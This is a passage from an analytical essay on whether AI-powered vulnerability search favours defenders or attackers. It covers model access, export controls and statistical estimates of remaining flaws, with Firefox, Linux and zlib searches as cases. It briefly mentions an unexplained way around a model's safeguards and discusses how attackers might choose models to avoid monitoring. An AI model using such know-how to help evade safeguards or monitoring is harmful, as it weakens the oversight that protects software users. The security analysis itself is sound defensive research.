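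Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the same problem, but worse. Large companies depend on their code, but the volunteers often lack the money and people to defend it. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups at Glasswing's launch, and in August it set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers scan and patch their projects. The credits pay for computing, but volunteers still have to find time to read the reports. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

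Defenders can also lose access. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government put both under export controls after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to more of its partners, including those abroad. An October article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result of such interventions as a de facto licensing system.

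The interruption was short compared with a six-month head start, but it affected only people using the models through Anthropic. An attacker who relies on an open-weight model doesn't face this risk, because nobody can recall the model once people have copied it. A defender can keep an open-weight model as a backup, but would then be searching with the same tool as the attacker.

### Attackers who can't use the best models

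Defenders can also have better access than attackers. The clearest case is when the attacker sells zero-day exploits, which lose much of their value once anyone else learns about the flaw. To use a hosted model, the seller has to send the target's code, the suspected flaw and eventually the working exploit through another company's computers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. A seller might reasonably decide this is too risky and settle for an open-weight model that is half a year behind.

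Defenders also want secrecy, because they don't want strangers reading their code or a list of its flaws. But a leak does them less harm if they repair the flaws quickly, whereas the seller is selling the secret itself. Some vetted customers can have their data deleted immediately. Anthropic lets eligible members of its verification programme keep immediate deletion for Mythos 5.2, and plans a system that would do the monitoring while the data stayed on the customer's own computers.

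This advantage should matter most against careful, well-funded attackers with valuable secrets, but some of those work for governments that can build or host a model themselves. A ransomware gang that expects to use an exploit within days has less reason to worry about a 30-day record, especially if it can open an account under a false name.

Developers can also search new code before they release it, when no outsider has a copy. This advantage doesn't depend on who has which model. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview this way. Searching before release doesn't help with code already in use, though, which an attacker can search with every new model.

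### Each new model restarts the race

Defenders have to search their systems again whenever a better model comes out. OpenAI released specialised security models in April, June, August and November 2026, and Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between April and November. The differences between models can be large. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for more than five times as many Linux flaws as in a July study with an earlier model. In Anthropic's test of rediscovering known flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic's ordinary range, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, which put it ahead of the restricted Mythos 5.1.

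A defender can still stay ahead through all of this if it is quick enough each time. Let L be the time between a model's release to the first defenders and the attacker getting an equally good one. Let d be how long a particular defender waits for access, and T the time it then needs to search its systems and install the repairs. It finishes in time if

d + T < L.

With L at six and a half months, a firm that waits for general release may have very little time left, and a firm whose customers take half a year to install updates will probably be late even if it gets access immediately.

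The inequality does not account for overlapping rounds of repairs. If a firm needs five months for each round and a better model is released every two or three months, the same engineers can be working on two or three rounds at once, even if the firm meets every deadline.

L also depends on decisions that defenders don't control. It is positive only because the companies with the strongest models keep the weights private and give defenders access first. If an open-weight developer took the lead, everyone would get the best model on the same day. L would be zero, and no defender could finish searching before attackers had the same tool.

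## How much of what is wrong a search finds

A defender who gets a good model early still has to find the flaws with it. Premise 3 requires only that the defender find every flaw the attacker would, but the surest way to do that is to find them all. Then no attacker has anything left to find, whichever model they use and however long they wait. A defender who finds only some of the flaws has to hope that attackers will miss the rest.

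### An unknown total

Coverage is the share of a system's flaws that a search finds. Defenders can't calculate it from the search results alone, because they don't know how many flaws the search missed. In April 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that it had found with Claude Mythos Preview, but those could have been 90% of the flaws in Firefox or 9%.

The amount of code searched does not show how many of its flaws were found. Software testers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests have run, but a line can run millions of times without revealing its flaw. Any video of the right kind used FFmpeg's faulty table of slices, but the table failed only when a frame had 65,536 slices. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a similar flaw in how Firefox lays out tables, which fuzzers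 had missed for years. A special setting for the height of a cell bypassed the usual limit, so a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed the space reserved for a number.

Reading every file helps a language model find flaws. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by Eddie Zhang that used a then-unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a web application. An autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, and the strongest hosted models found it only some of the time. A model running on local hardware found it every time, because a simple harness took the model through the whole program file by file. Almost every model noticed the flaw once it reached the right file.

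Reading all the code ensures that a search doesn't miss a flaw because it never looked at that code, but some flaws are hard to see even in the right place. In David and Gervais's experiment, the models had the right file from the start and still found the known flaw in only 6 of 54 attempts.

### Estimating the rest from two runs

Defenders can estimate how many vulnerabilities a system has by applying capture-recapture to two runs of a search. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry a mark.

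Suppose one run on the gym's software finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are common to both. The first run therefore found 30 of the second run's 50, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, then its 60 flaws are 60% of the total, and the total is 100:

60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

The two runs found 80 different flaws between them (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 remain unseen.

This estimate assumes that the second run's findings are a fair sample of all the flaws, which is usually false because some flaws are much easier to find than others, and both runs tend to find the easy ones. Suppose the software has 50 easy flaws, which each run has a 90% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, which each run has a 10% chance of finding. On average each run finds 55 flaws (45 easy and 10 hard), and about 41.5 are common to both. The formula gives a total of about 73. The two runs have found 68 or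 69 different flaws, so the defender expects to find four or five more, but about 81 remain, nearly all of them hard.

Flaws that neither run could ever find don't affect the figures. The 60, 50 and 30 in the first example would be the same if the gym's software contained another 900 such flaws.

False alarms push the estimate up instead, because two runs seldom report the same nonexistent flaw. PentesterLab also describes a search system built by Joseph Thacker and a colleague, in which about 80% of the raw findings were false. Adding an agent that tried to disprove each finding lowered this only to about 60%. If 80% of the findings in the gym example were false and none of the false ones repeated, the raw counts would be 300 and 250, and the formula would give a total of 2,500.

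The estimate is also too high if the runs look in different places. If two agents read different files, they have no findings in common, and the formula divides by zero. Cloudflare's agents look for different kinds of attack, so its count of duplicates can't simply be put into the formula.

A defender who makes two complete runs of the same kind and confirms the findings can treat the resulting estimate as a rough minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is only weak evidence that the search is nearly finished.

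### The chance that the next attempt finds something new

Another method estimates the chance that the next attempt will find a flaw that no earlier attempt found, and doesn't estimate the total. A simple estimate of this chance, which goes back to the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the number of flaws found exactly once divided by the number of attempts.

Suppose a defender makes 1,000 attempts, each of which finds one flaw or none. Together they find 40 different flaws, 12 of them only once. The chance that the next attempt finds a new flaw is then about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. This estimate comes from treating each attempt in turn as if it came last, in which case 12 of the 1,000 would have found a flaw that the other 999 had not.

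A defender can use this to estimate the cost of continuing to search. Carlini and colleagues paid about $20 per attempt on OpenBSD, and at that rate the next new flaw would cost roughly $1,700 to find. The defender can compare this cost with the harm such a flaw might do.

The probability that a search finds a given flaw depends on the model and harness as well as the software. Defenders can use it to estimate what another search with that set-up is likely to find, so it's also a fair guide to what an attacker using the same set-up would find. It doesn't apply to a newer model, which may easily find flaws that the current one almost always misses.

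### What more computing power buys

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used this way of thinking to study how fuzzing improves with more machines. They borrow the word "species" from ecology for anything a fuzzer can discover, such as a flaw or a branch of the code. If each random input has a chance pᵢ of revealing species i, the expected number of species found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

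Each term is the chance that at least one of the n inputs reveals that species. With 1,000 inputs, the fuzzer is almost certain to find a flaw that one input in 100 reveals, but has only about a 10% chance of finding a flaw that one input in 10,000 reveals.

Researchers ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. The largest set had 263 programs, with 58 million lines of code in total. Another had 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability.

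In one fuzzing study, finding the same flaws faster took proportionally more machines. With 512 times the machines, the fuzzer found in under a minute what had taken almost six hours. Finding more flaws in the same time took far more machines, because each doubling added only about the same number of discoveries. Finding new flaws at a steady rate would therefore take exponentially more machines. On the largest set, a straight line relating discoveries to doublings explained more than 98% of the variation.

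Böhme and Falk estimated the results for larger fleets instead of running them. They took the times at which one fuzzer made its discoveries and divided them by two for twice the machines, by four for four times the machines, and so on. The proportional speed-up follows almost directly from this method. The exponential growth in the number of machines needed reflects an observed slowdown in new discoveries as a search goes on. That estimate is a little optimistic, because real machines lose some time coordinating their work.

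This pattern would arise if some flaws were much harder to find than others. Suppose one flaw takes about a thousand inputs to find, the next two thousand, the next four thousand, and so on. With twice as many machines, a search would find any given flaw in half the time, but it would find only one more flaw in the same time. In Böhme and Falk's tests, the fuzzer found one known vulnerability within twenty seconds in all twenty of its runs, and never found two of the others.

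On some programs, fuzzing did even worse than the exponential pattern. On Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines reached no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, which reads XML files, progress unexpectedly sped up, and three months of fuzzing showed two separate phases of steady growth. Defenders should therefore be careful about treating a slowdown as the end of the search.

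The formula poses a problem for the symmetric-access argument, because it implies that an attacker can find flaws the defender missed even when both run equally large searches. Suppose each doubling of the inputs adds two flaws on average. The defender tries n inputs and repairs every flaw they reveal, then an attacker tries another n with the same fuzzer. Together they have tried 2n inputs, so the attacker finds an average of S(2n) − S(n) flaws, which is two. This holds whether n is a thousand or a billion, as long as each doubling still adds two flaws.

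The defender therefore doesn't benefit when both sides search more, but does benefit from searching more than the attacker. A defender who tries ten times as many inputs as the attacker reduces the expected number of flaws the attacker finds from two to about 0.3, and a hundred times as many reduces it to about 0.03. Drexler's plan to give the defence far greater resources makes good sense on these figures, at least while both sides use the same tool.

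The law may not apply to language models. Fuzzers choose inputs more or less at random, while an agent can read the code, learn what earlier agents found and look elsewhere. The work needed for a first pass through every file is roughly proportional to the size of the program, and the pass may find flaws at a fairly steady rate until every file has been read. Repeated attempts on the same files would then probably find fewer and fewer new flaws.

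A proper test would keep the model and harness the same, double the number of attempts several times, and count the new flaws after each doubling. The large searches of Firefox and Linux in 2026 can't settle the question, because the model, the harness or both changed between searches.

### Whether the flaws can run out

Security researchers were arguing about how many flaws remain long before language models could look for them. In The Atlantic in May 2014, Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, as part of the debate over whether the US government should disclose the flaws it finds or keep them for spying. Each repair removes a noticeable share of what attackers could use if flaws are sparse, but hardly matters if they are dense, in which case the money would be better spent on something else. The security expert Dan Geer took up the question that August in a keynote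 at the Black Hat security conference and credited Schneier's article for it.

Ten years earlier, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla used a public database of reported vulnerabilities to check whether discoveries in a given program tailed off as it aged. He could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for years, which would mean that finding and fixing vulnerabilities had done little to reduce the number that remained.

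Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter got a more hopeful answer in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied fifteen releases of OpenBSD over seven and a half years and traced each reported vulnerability back to the release that introduced it. They found that 62% of the vulnerabilities predated the first release in the study, and that people reported these less often over time. But the decline was slow, and half of the old vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to come to light. Twenty years later, Anthropic's researchers still found a serious flaw in OpenBSD.

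The two studies are easier to reconcile if new code keeps adding flaws. Suppose each release of a program adds 20 flaws, and the search before the next release finds half of all those present. The program eventually has 40 flaws before each search and 20 after it, so every search finds 20. If a better tool then finds 90%, the program eventually has about 22 flaws before each search and 2 after it, but every search still finds 20. In the long run, each search finds as many flaws as each release adds, whatever share of the flaws it catches, so the rate of discovery can stay constant even when few flaws remain.

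*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses the theory of computation to consider whether vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense. It concludes that the supply of vulnerabilities may be practically unlimited, and therefore favours fast patching and resilient systems. This is a useful warning against assuming that flaws must run out. But the theory covers all possible programs, so it can't show how many flaws remain in a particular library that people have studied for thirty years.

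In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), by contrast, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argues that the defects are finite and that defenders can soon find them all. Mozilla's engineers had found no kind of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. They also hadn't seen any that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Firefox is built in modules so that people can understand it, and Holley thinks this limits how strange its flaws can be. He adds that programs written largely by AI might be harder for people to understand, and that their flaws might then become more complex at least as fast as the tools improve.

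Holley's evidence is better for judging the kinds of flaw than their number, since a browser could contain thousands of flaws of familiar kinds. A flaw is also much easier to follow once someone has explained it, so deciding afterwards that a person could have found it is a weak test.

The security company Aisle, which has a commercial interest in the answer, accepts that the supply of flaws is finite but thinks it is nowhere near exhausted. Its paper *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each stronger tool finds flaws that earlier tools couldn't reach, and points out that a decade of automated testing didn't find all the flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It also cites rising prices for exploits, which can reach $9 million for a chain that works against an iPhone. But prices would also rise if usable iPhone flaws were becoming scarce, so this evidence fits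 Holley's view at least as well.

### Firefox before and after Mythos Preview

The number of flaws found can rise or fall because the stock of flaws has changed, the search has become stronger, or new code has added more flaws. Changes in effort and in counting rules can also affect the number. All of these factors affect the figures for Firefox, which are the most detailed available to the public.

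Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. The fixes went into Firefox 148. Firefox 150 followed in April with 271 fixes, which Anthropic described as more than ten times the earlier number.

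| Period or release | Flaws | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| A typical month in 2025 | 20 to 30 | All security fixes |
| Firefox 148 | 22 | Fixes for flaws found with Opus 4.6 |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month | All security fixes |
| Firefox 150 | 271 | Fixes for flaws found with Mythos Preview |
| April 2026 | 423 | All security fixes |
| Firefox 159, October 2026 | 167 | Published vulnerabilities in one release |

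Mozilla credits the tenfold rise to both the better model and its own harness, and its figures don't separate their effects. It built the harness on top of its fuzzing system after the first reports from Anthropic. Its engineers first watched the agents work and adjusted the instructions, then ran many agents at once on separate virtual machines, each with one file to search. They were already finding serious flaws this way with Opus 4.6 when Mythos Preview arrived and they put it into the same system.

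Mozilla also put much more effort into security that spring. Of the 423 flaws it fixed in April, outside researchers reported 41, and Mozilla found another 111 itself in addition to the 271. It found 37 of those 111 through fuzzing and other older techniques, which is more than it fixed in total in a typical month of 2025. A better language model can't directly explain why the older techniques found more flaws.

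Some of the flaws were certainly old, and a stronger search exposed them. Mozilla published a dozen of its reports, including one on a 15-year-old flaw and one on a 20-year-old flaw. But it chose the dozen somewhat arbitrarily, so they don't show how many of the 271 flaws were old.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It usually didn't build exploits to test whether the flaws were usable, and an attacker would generally need to combine several to take over the browser. Mozilla's logs also recorded many attempts to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that researchers had used before. They all failed because Mozilla had changed the design to block that whole type of attack. Finding no flaws is much better evidence of security when logs record real attempts to find them.

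It is hard to tell from later counts whether the stock is shrinking, because Mozilla has changed how it publishes them. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that the company used to group memory flaws it found internally under a single identifier, and now gives each one its own. Mozilla also moved to faster releases in September. Its list of advisories shows Firefox 158 to 161 coming out two weeks apart, so each release has less time to accumulate fixes.

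Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, reports 76 vulnerabilities at the end of September. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports 167 in Firefox 159 four weeks later, 108 of them high severity. If the 167 represent two weeks of fixes, the weekly rate was about 84, compared with about 99 in April. This comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that Firefox is running out of flaws. Mozilla wrote in May that it hadn't found them all.

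In November, a search using another model provided a partial check on Mozilla's coverage. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated the new flaws as high severity. Firefox therefore still had at least 81 serious flaws more than six months after the 271 fixes, even though Mozilla had kept searching.

Some of those 81 may have been missed in April, while others may have entered Firefox afterwards. The flaws' ages would help to distinguish the two groups. It would be more informative to run GPT-6 Cyber on the version of Firefox from before the April repairs. If it found 200 of the 271, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber would be finding largely the same flaws, and Mozilla could use capture-recapture to estimate from the overlap how many both had missed. The current version can't provide this overlap because Mozilla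 has already removed the flaws it knew about.

### Linux and zlib

The effect of a stronger search is clearer in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* reports on research by Yan Shoshitaishvili and his undergraduates at Arizona State University. They had found about 300 flaws in the kernel with older GPT models when they read in a newspaper that Mythos had found 479. They attributed the difference to the workflow around Mythos, gave three GPT models similar workflows, and reached about 600. After they trained the models on the properties of past vulnerabilities, the total rose to about 1,000.

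Most of the increase probably came from better searches finding flaws that were already present. Although Linux changes constantly, new code is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The new totals also don't mean that repairs were failing to reduce the number of flaws. The team was finding flaws faster than it could report them with proper research and proposed fixes, so many of them must still have been in the code during the later searches.

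OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes one run that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine gain greater control, and drafted patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), an earlier model with the same research harness had produced working exploits for only 166. A defender who had repaired all 166 might have thought the kernel was in good shape while it still had hundreds of flaws that the next model could exploit.

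The compression library zlib may be closer to having no vulnerabilities left to find. It is small and old, it changes slowly, and experts have reviewed it heavily. The search of zlib was part of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme with the security company Trail of Bits that combines AI search with expert review to help open-source maintainers. According to PentesterLab's account of the field report, GPT-5.5-Cyber concluded that another reading of the code was unlikely to be productive, and instead spent about a day building a fuzzing laboratory with test programs for around a dozen of the library's entry points.

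One of these tests crashed zlib, but the model found that the crash required a state the calling program was unlikely to create. A search might produce roughly this result because zlib has few flaws left to find, or because the model stopped reading the code too early. A second search by a stronger model would help distinguish these explanations. Because zlib changes so slowly, any serious flaw the second search found would probably be an old one that GPT-5.5-Cyber had missed.

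## Whether defender and attacker find the same flaws

Most searches miss some flaws, so defenders depend on overlap, the share of the attacker's findings that they have also found. Premise 3 requires it to be 100%. Overlap is hard to measure directly because attackers don't publish what they find. Researchers have instead studied how often two people report the same flaw, and in 2026 several groups measured how often two AI searches find the same one.

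### How often people find the same flaw

Before AI search, this question mattered mainly in the debate over whether governments should keep flaws secret so they can use them for spying. If others are likely to find the same flaw, a government that doesn't disclose it puts its own citizens at risk.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. CyberScoop reports that the study's figures for other periods range from 0.87% after 90 days to 40% after 14 years. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years.

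*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate in developers' records of more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of the flaws. The rate ranged from 3.4% for OpenSSL, where only two flaws had duplicates, to 21.9% for the Android operating system. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original had counted some duplicates that Google's own fuzzing system produced and some repeat reports by the same person.

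Herr and colleagues think the gap between the two studies comes largely from differences in data and methods. The owners of the RAND collection wanted working exploits, and may have favoured flaws that other people were unlikely to find. Ablon and Bogart could also count a flaw as rediscovered only once it became public, so they missed any that a second intelligence agency had found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues started from flaws that had already been reported, in products where many people search for flaws to earn rewards and report them to the same developer. But they stopped counting rediscoveries of a flaw once it became public, since people have little reason to report a known flaw.

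*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 31,000 security reports on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It separated flaws in stable releases, which ordinary users run, from flaws found only in development releases, which mostly testers run.

| Releases | Average days to patch | Flaws found again |
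|---|---|---|
| Chromium, development | 12 | 4.3% |
| Firefox, stable | 74 | 9.3% |
| Chromium, stable | 81 | 8.6% |
| Firefox, development | 103 | 12.4% |

The longer a flaw stayed open, the more often somebody else found it, with one small exception. A low rediscovery rate can therefore mean only that the developer fixed flaws quickly. Atefi and colleagues also found that outside bug hunters, the developers' own teams and real attackers tended to find different types of flaw, so friendly searchers may overlap more with each other than with attackers.

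RAND's figure comes closest to measuring overlap, because it starts from a collection of flaws that someone had already turned into exploits. The collection's owners could expect about 94% of those flaws to remain undiscovered by others after a year. Premise 3 was far from true for human searchers, though few defenders at the time could search as thoroughly as an AI system can.

### Duplicate reports since AI search

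AI could considerably increase the overlap between the flaws that defenders and attackers find, because thousands of people now search with the same few models. Open-source developers discussed this in April and May 2026 in a mailing-list thread called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs are reported more than once. Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, wrote that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Others argued that developers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public.

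A third is well above the 2017 figure of 12.7%, but it's an informal estimate for one project. Gutmann (2026) also pointed out that Claude finds "at least some different stuff each time" it is given the same query.

Both observations can be true. Suppose a hundred people search the same program, and each has a 2% chance of finding a certain flaw. The chance that at least two of them report it is about 60%, so the maintainers will see plenty of duplicates. But if one of the hundred is an attacker who finds the flaw, each of the others still has a 98% chance of having missed it. A crowd's repeated discoveries help a project like Samba because the whole crowd reports to it. The firm behind the gym's software probably has no such crowd and has to rely on its own runs.

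### Two runs of the same model

The most useful test of equal access is to give both sides the same model. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 models twice each on a real program that passes requests on to language models. The program's flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised them. Removing duplicates and checking the findings left 265 confirmed security flaws.

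They compared each model's two runs by dividing the number of flaws that both runs found by the number that either run found. This ratio, J, ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. If the two runs find equally many flaws, and one belongs to a defender and the other to an attacker, the overlap is

2J / (1 + J),

which gives 52% for the least consistent model and 91% for the most consistent.

GLM-5.3, the model that found the most flaws, averaged 121 per run and found 160 different flaws across its two runs. The runs therefore had 82 flaws in common, and each found about 39 that the other missed. If a defender had run GLM-5.3 once and repaired everything it reported, an attacker who also ran it once would still have found about 39 flaws.

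*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated passes help models find known flaws. The researchers, who worked with Aisle, used 95 flaws that Aisle's AI system had found in eight open-source projects. They had ten small, cheap models each make four passes over the files containing each flaw, without a description of it. Another model judged whether each finding described the flaw's cause and not just its location. Each model found 12 to 20 more flaws in four passes than in one. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed that flaw in at least one of the four passes.

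Repeated AI searches find some flaws much more reliably than others. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five set-ups of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript programs and compared the results with those of a static analyser that their company, Snyk, sells. Of the 158 Claude findings that the analyser also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that the analyser did not report, only 22 appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared in just one.

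Some of those 161 were false alarms, so the figures don't show how repeatable Claude's real discoveries are. Repetition also doesn't distinguish true findings from false ones. In one program, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the program only wrote the query to a log. In another, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw, which was probably a real one that the analyser had missed. Bagnall had the impression that Samba's invalid reports were each wrong in a different way, but models can evidently make the same mistake repeatedly too.

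### How many flaws are left for the attacker

Suppose each run finds flaw i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other runs. The defender makes m runs and repairs everything they find, and the attacker then makes n runs with the same system. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if all m of the defender's runs miss it, which has probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ, and at least one of the attacker's runs finds it, which has probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of flaws left for the attacker is therefore

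Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. Each run has a 50% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding any given hard one. The attacker makes ten runs.

| Defender's runs | Expected flaws left for the attacker | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 99% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 500 | 0.03 | 3% |

Nearly all the remaining flaws are hard ones. Ten defensive runs already find about 92% of the roughly 55 flaws the attacker would find if the defender did nothing. The attacker is still almost certain to get in, because one flaw may be enough. The defender has to make about fifty times as many runs as the attacker before premise 3 probably holds.

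The danger comes mainly from flaws of intermediate difficulty, because the defender finds the very easy ones and the attacker misses the extremely hard ones. When both sides make the same number of runs, the worst case is a flaw that each side has an even chance of finding over all its runs. There is then a one-in-four chance that the defender misses it and the attacker finds it.

The defender can lower this worst case by making more runs. If the defender makes ten times as many runs as the attacker, no flaw has more than a 3.5% chance of being missed by the defender and then found by the attacker. At fifty times as many, the limit is about 0.7%. The defender can calculate these limits without knowing how hard the remaining flaws are to find, but still needs a rough idea of how many runs the attacker can make.

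Real runs are not fully independent. Simecek and colleagues found that a model's four passes agreed with each other more than independent passes would, even after allowing for the model's strength and the flaw's difficulty. A model that has missed a flaw several times is probably bad at finding that particular flaw. A defender who puts average probabilities into the formula will therefore overestimate what the hundredth run will find.

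### When the attacker has a different model

The formula also assumes that a flaw is equally hard for both sides to find. If each of the attacker's runs finds flaw i with a different probability, qᵢ, the expected number left becomes

Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ].

Because of this, the defence in the last example no longer works. Suppose the defender's model can never find two of the hundred flaws, but each run of the attacker's model has a 50% chance of finding either of them. The attacker can still expect to find about two flaws after 500 defensive runs, or after 5,000. Extra runs only help with flaws that the defender's model has some chance of finding.

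Real models have gaps like this. In the largest of Snyk's test programs, Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same results each time at its higher effort setting. But in all five runs it missed every path-traversal flaw on the analyser's list. These flaws let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. A defender who judged the search by its consistency would have thought it nearly complete.

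A newer model can expose many such gaps at once. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight AI agents review 265 past code changes, each of which had introduced a flaw into Firefox, OpenSSL or one of seven other projects. The agents were asked to review each change as if a developer had just proposed it. An agent got credit only if it explained the actual flaw.

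GPT-5.6 sol found 148 of the flaws, and its successor GPT-6 sol found 202 with the same harness and effort setting. If a defender had searched with GPT-5.6 sol and an attacker had waited for GPT-6 sol, the defender would have missed 58 of the 202 flaws the attacker found, an overlap of 71%. With the models swapped, the defender would have missed only four of the attacker's 148, an overlap of 97%. Each model made only one run, so a second run of GPT-5.6 sol would probably have found some of the 58. Even so, the difference is large for two models released within a few months of each other.

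In 68% of the study's misses, the agent reported a problem in the right file, but it was the wrong problem. One nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program would later release. All eight agents reported a problem in that file, but four said the program was failing to release the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake. A programmer who investigated such a report might notice the real flaw, but one who fixed only the reported problem could leave the real one in place or make it worse.

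### Blind spots that both sides share

A flaw that neither side can find does no harm for now. In the formula, pᵢ and qᵢ are both zero, so the flaw adds nothing to what the attacker can expect to find. It becomes dangerous when someone has a better model, a different kind of tool or enough skill to find it by hand.

Different AI agents often seem to miss the same flaws. In Yang and colleagues' study, eight agents found 242 of the 265 flaws between them, and all eight missed the other 23. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would have been less than one. The researchers suggest several explanations, including hard flaws, overly strict marking and shared training data, but say their results can't distinguish between them. Hard flaws alone could produce this pattern, even if the models had been trained on completely different data.

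In the *HoF-Bench* test, all ten models missed the same 11 of the 95 flaws, even with a briefing on the surrounding code. Nine of the 11 were in programs written in C, where the evidence for a flaw is often spread across many functions. Aisle's system had found all 11, so the misses reflect the limits of ten small models using the same simple harness. A defender relying on those models would have left the 11 flaws open to an attacker with a system like Aisle's, though an attacker with the same set-up would have missed them too. Similarly, Mythos Preview found the FFmpeg slice-number flaw, but the three public models that David and Gervais tested did not.

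Van der Baan (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Symmetry Problem*, an essay for the security consultancy NCC Group. He argues that attack and defence tools learn from the same published record of flaws, which favours flaws that are easy to demonstrate and describe. Both therefore do well on familiar types and miss flaws in business logic, where the program runs as written but breaks a rule of the business. A skilled person who understands the business can then exploit flaws that neither side's AI finds. Van der Baan's main example is a website that returns a record without checking that the user is entitled to it, which is essentially the gym's flaw.

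He is right that two evenly matched AI systems can both miss a flaw that a person could exploit. But his evidence that AI can't find these flaws comes mostly from 2024 and 2025. He cites XBOW, an AI system that topped a leaderboard of bug hunters mainly by finding simpler flaws, and a benchmark in which AI testers succeeded about 87% of the time on known flaws and 13% under realistic conditions. He also notes that the flaws Google's Big Sleep system found in 2024 were all memory errors.

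In the 2026 studies, AI found many of the flaws he had in mind. Of the 95 flaws Aisle's system had found, 37 involved authentication or authorisation, the checks on who a user is and what that user may do. Where these flaws were in JavaScript code, an average of eight of the ten small models rediscovered each one. Galea Curmi and Wilde's 265 flaws included 68 ways round a policy or safeguard and 25 failures of authentication or authorisation. A current model would probably find the gym's unchecked form easily.

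Logic errors are still harder to find than memory errors. In Yang and colleagues' study, agents found an average of 51.5% of logic errors and 73.1% of memory errors, and 13 of the 23 flaws that every agent missed were logic errors. But GPT-6 sol beat GPT-5.6 sol by 24 percentage points on logic errors, so at least part of this gap is closing. A low chance of finding a flaw is also much better for the defender than no chance, because extra runs can make up for it. The hardest cases are probably those where the code gives no hint of the rule, as with the gym's front-desk staff.

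### What people still find

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, directly tested whether people find things that AI-assisted searchers miss. They recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, the kind of attack a red team carries out, and paired them by experience. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. One member of each pair could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a fast and cheap model, and the other could not use AI.

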